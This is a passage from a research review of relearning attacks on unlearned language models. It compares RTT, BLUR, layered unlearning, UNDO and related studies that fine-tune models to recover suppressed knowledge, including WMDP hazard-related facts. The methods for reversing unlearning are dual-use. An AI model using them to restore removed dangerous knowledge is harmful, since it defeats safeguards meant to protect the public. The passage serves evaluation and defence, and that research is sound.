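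The larger gap is that Deeb and Roger had no ignorant model for the facts learned in pretraining. Patterns in the questions can reveal answers, as Feng and colleagues found with TOFU. In the invented example, if such patterns alone brought an ignorant model to 35% on V, recovery above that level would be (57 − 35)/(64 − 35), or 76%. Recovery would fall to half only if the patterns brought the model to 50%, which seems unlikely for filtered questions about separate facts. RMU on birthdays is the only case of high recovery with both controls, and it supports the same conclusion.

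### What the attack data give away

Other relearning tests differ mainly in how much their training data reveal about the test answers. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used data that should not be enough to answer the test questions. The BLUR benchmark grades its attack data by how close they are to the forgotten subject.

| Test | Attack data | What the data could teach about the test |
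|---|---|---|
| BLADE | The TOFU forget set | The answers themselves |
| RTT | Other forgotten facts in the same format | Little, if the facts are independent |
| Hu, Fu and colleagues, TOFU | Pairs about the same authors that never name the book in question | Nothing measurable |
| Hu, Fu and colleagues, WMDP | General text on the subjects of 15 questions | No direct answers, though background could help with guessing |
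| BLUR | Text close to the subject, text further away, or Lorem Ipsum | No direct answers |
| Qian and colleagues | Some folds of the questions, or matching text | Any facts the folds share, and possibly more from the text |

In the TOFU experiment, Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten authors. They chose one book by each author and removed from the attack data every question-answer pair that named it. They then checked whether the attacked model could produce the title. After light unlearning, it did so in more than 70% of cases. Longer unlearning made recovery harder.

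They also trained an ordinary Phi-1.5 that had never learned about the authors on the attack data. It produced none of the titles before or after training. Invented book titles are hard to guess, so this is a cleaner control than any multiple-choice test allows. In a similar check on passages from Harry Potter, the overlap score also did not improve, going from 0.145 before training to 0.141 after.

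They have no such control for WMDP, but they varied the attack text. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions after gradient ascent and then relearning.

| Relearning text | WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| General knowledge, in German | 43.8% |
| General knowledge, in English | 47.8% |

Training on gibberish did not bring the answers back, so further training alone was not enough here. The German text worked almost as well as the English, so the model was not just copying phrases. Some of the gain could still be new learning, since background knowledge helps eliminate wrong options. Hu and colleagues based the text on articles related to 15 WMDP questions, so anyone who copies the design should exclude those questions from the test.

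The measured recovery also depends on the answer format. For a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with RMU, the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions, raising it from 30.9% to 48.1%, compared with 51.8% for the original model. It recovered little on open questions, where a judge scoring answers out of ten gave the original model 5.9, the unlearned model 1.9 and the attacked model 2.2. Most of the attacked model's open answers repeated a single token.

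### Whether subject or wording matters more

In BLUR, retraining an unlearned model on text closer to the forgotten subject generally restored more of its original answers. The score is the overlap between the model's answers and those it gave before unlearning. For gradient ascent on WMDP, it rose from 0.12 to 0.31 after retraining on closely related text, to 0.17 after general college biology, and to 0.15 after Lorem Ipsum. BLUR has no relearning data for TOFU because it is hard to grade how close a text is to invented facts.

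Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two flaws in this comparison. The three sets differ in size, so one pass over each gives the model a different amount of training. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a score taken at a fixed point can miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of steps and kept the best score for each, the advantage of closely related text largely disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even Lorem Ipsum did about as well as the other sets.

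They argue that similar wording matters more than a shared subject, and they tested this on TOFU. The target questions asked for an author's full name, given a birthplace and date. One attack set had other questions about the same authors, and the second used the target questions' wording to ask for different authors' names. Retraining on the second set restored the forgotten names much better. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, it recovered names within a few updates, while retraining on the first set recovered nothing.

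The first set contained some of the answers. One of its questions asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer is Kuwait City. A target question reverses this, asking for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date. The attack data therefore included both the name and one of the clues. This overlap should have helped the first set, so its failure is further evidence that wording mattered.

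Yoon and colleagues explain the result by separating the stock phrases in an answer from the name it contains. Unlearning suppressed the phrases more than the names. Training on other answers with the same phrases restored them, and the names then returned too.

An attack that uses the right subject but the wrong format can therefore make hidden knowledge look gone. RTT is less prone to this error because T and V use the same format. But a shared format also makes it easier for the model to learn patterns from T that help on V, which is another reason to run the ignorant control.

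### Whether newer methods resist

**Layered unlearning** is meant to stop one attack from undoing all the unlearning at once. Qian and colleagues divide the forget set into folds A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while retaining B and C, then unlearns A and B while retaining C, and finally unlearns all three. They hope each stage creates a separate mechanism for suppressing knowledge. To test this on Zephyr-7B, they retrained the model on every selection of one or two folds and scored it on the rest. The table shows some of the WMDP results.

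| Trained on → tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B → A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| A → C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

The protection works in only one direction. An attacker who holds fold C learns little about A, but one who holds A recovers more of C than they would after ordinary RMU. A developer can't choose which facts an attacker will have, so the worst case is the fairer measure. Across all the three-fold attacks, the highest score was 54% for RMU and 56% for the layered version. But layering improved SimNPO, lowering its highest score from 57% to 47%.

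For both versions of RMU, training on text recovered more accuracy than training on questions, and Qian and colleagues conclude that training on text is the stronger attack. They may be right, but text can also contain facts that the questions leave out, so some of the extra accuracy could be new learning. Measuring how much would require running the same training on a model that never learned the facts.

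Before the attack, the model's accuracy on fold A after Layered RMU was 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that knew nothing should not score that low on a fold of this size. It had probably learned either to avoid the right answers, which requires some knowledge of them, or to favour a letter that was seldom correct.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained some small models on both wanted and unwanted material, and others, the filtered models, on the wanted material alone. They then trained a model that had seen both to imitate a filtered model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When both were trained on the unwanted material, the imitator learned it much faster. A new model that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs learned it about as slowly as the filtered model did. Two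 models can therefore give the same answers while one still holds the knowledge, so no set of questions could replace this kind of retraining test.

Their method, UNDO, unlearns in the usual way, damages the resulting weights, and trains the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning harder but repair more expensive. In experiments on removing Korean and on removing multiplication and division, the strongest settings matched the resistance of a filtered model for 60–80% of the computing cost of retraining.

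The attack in those experiments trained the model directly on Korean text or on multiplication and division, and the test used new examples. Because these are skills, the attack certainly taught the model something. The result is still meaningful because the filtered model, which had not learned the skill beforehand, received the same attack and serves as the control.

The WMDP results are weaker. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha = 0.25$, and relearning was slower than after RMU or another standard method alone. But the model lost about five points on MMLU, and its trade-off between resistance to relearning and general ability was similar to that of other methods. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the value they used for Korean and arithmetic, MMLU accuracy fell to 25%. They attribute this to limited computing power, which allowed them to repair the model with only 0.015% as much text as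 Google used to train it.

The WMDP attacks retrained models on the benchmark's corpora and on questions generated from them, but not on the test questions. However, the biology corpus includes papers that the test questions were based on, so the attack could have taught some of the answers. There is no Gemma model trained on filtered data with which to measure how many. Comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute scores, because Lee and colleagues tried several attacks on each method and reported the strongest.

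Rewording the forget set before unlearning is a defence that takes fewer resources. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the TOFU name questions in varied ways. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on these versions, their attack recovered no names, and the model also kept more of its other knowledge. But the attack questions kept their original wording, so they resembled the reworded forget set much less than the original one. A fairer test would also reword the attack questions.

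RTT results from 2026 show some progress. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that adding its method, MCU, lowers accuracy on the held-out facts after RTT when models are matched on accuracy before the attack. RMU remains easy to reverse. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest relearning attack raised Llama-3.1-8B's WMDP accuracy by 27 points after unlearning with RMU and by 30 points after unlearning with a variant, Adaptive-RMU.

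### When the knowledge does not come back

A failed attack is weak evidence that the facts were removed. The simplest alternative explanation is that unlearning badly damaged the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* attacked 11 unlearned models, and those whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little accuracy. They would have ranked among the most secure if judged by recovery alone. Researchers can check for this by reporting accuracy on T as well as V, because a model's score on V is uninformative if it can't learn even the answers it is trained on.

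The attack may also have been too weak. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning on harmful material difficult. They had to search more learning rates and training lengths than usual to raise the model's accuracy to that of the original model after the same training. With a smaller search, they might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Facts hidden in separate parts of a model are harder to detect, because restoring one may do nothing for the others. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues taught a model long lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together, made it forget them, and retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the longest retraining brought "Mark" back in every test. With three appearances it came back in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. Recovery depended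 on how strongly the attack data and the target were linked. RTT deliberately uses facts with no such links, which makes a positive result convincing but may also make a negative result more likely.

A thorough search takes many fine-tuning runs. With six learning rates and two test pools, each unlearned model needs 12. Three methods on four datasets would need 144 runs, plus 48 for the original model and more for a model never trained on the facts. Attacking every combination of folds, as Qian and colleagues did, takes six attacks with three folds and 14 with four.

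Some developers may not need to remove knowledge completely. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that making it hard enough to access could be sufficient for safety, although they think this is difficult to verify. RTT requires fine-tuning the model. Users who can only send prompts can't do that, but anyone who downloads open weights can, and customers of a company that offers fine-tuning as a service may be able to. For models released in either of these ways, a high recovery rate means that unlearning has not made the knowledge inaccessible.
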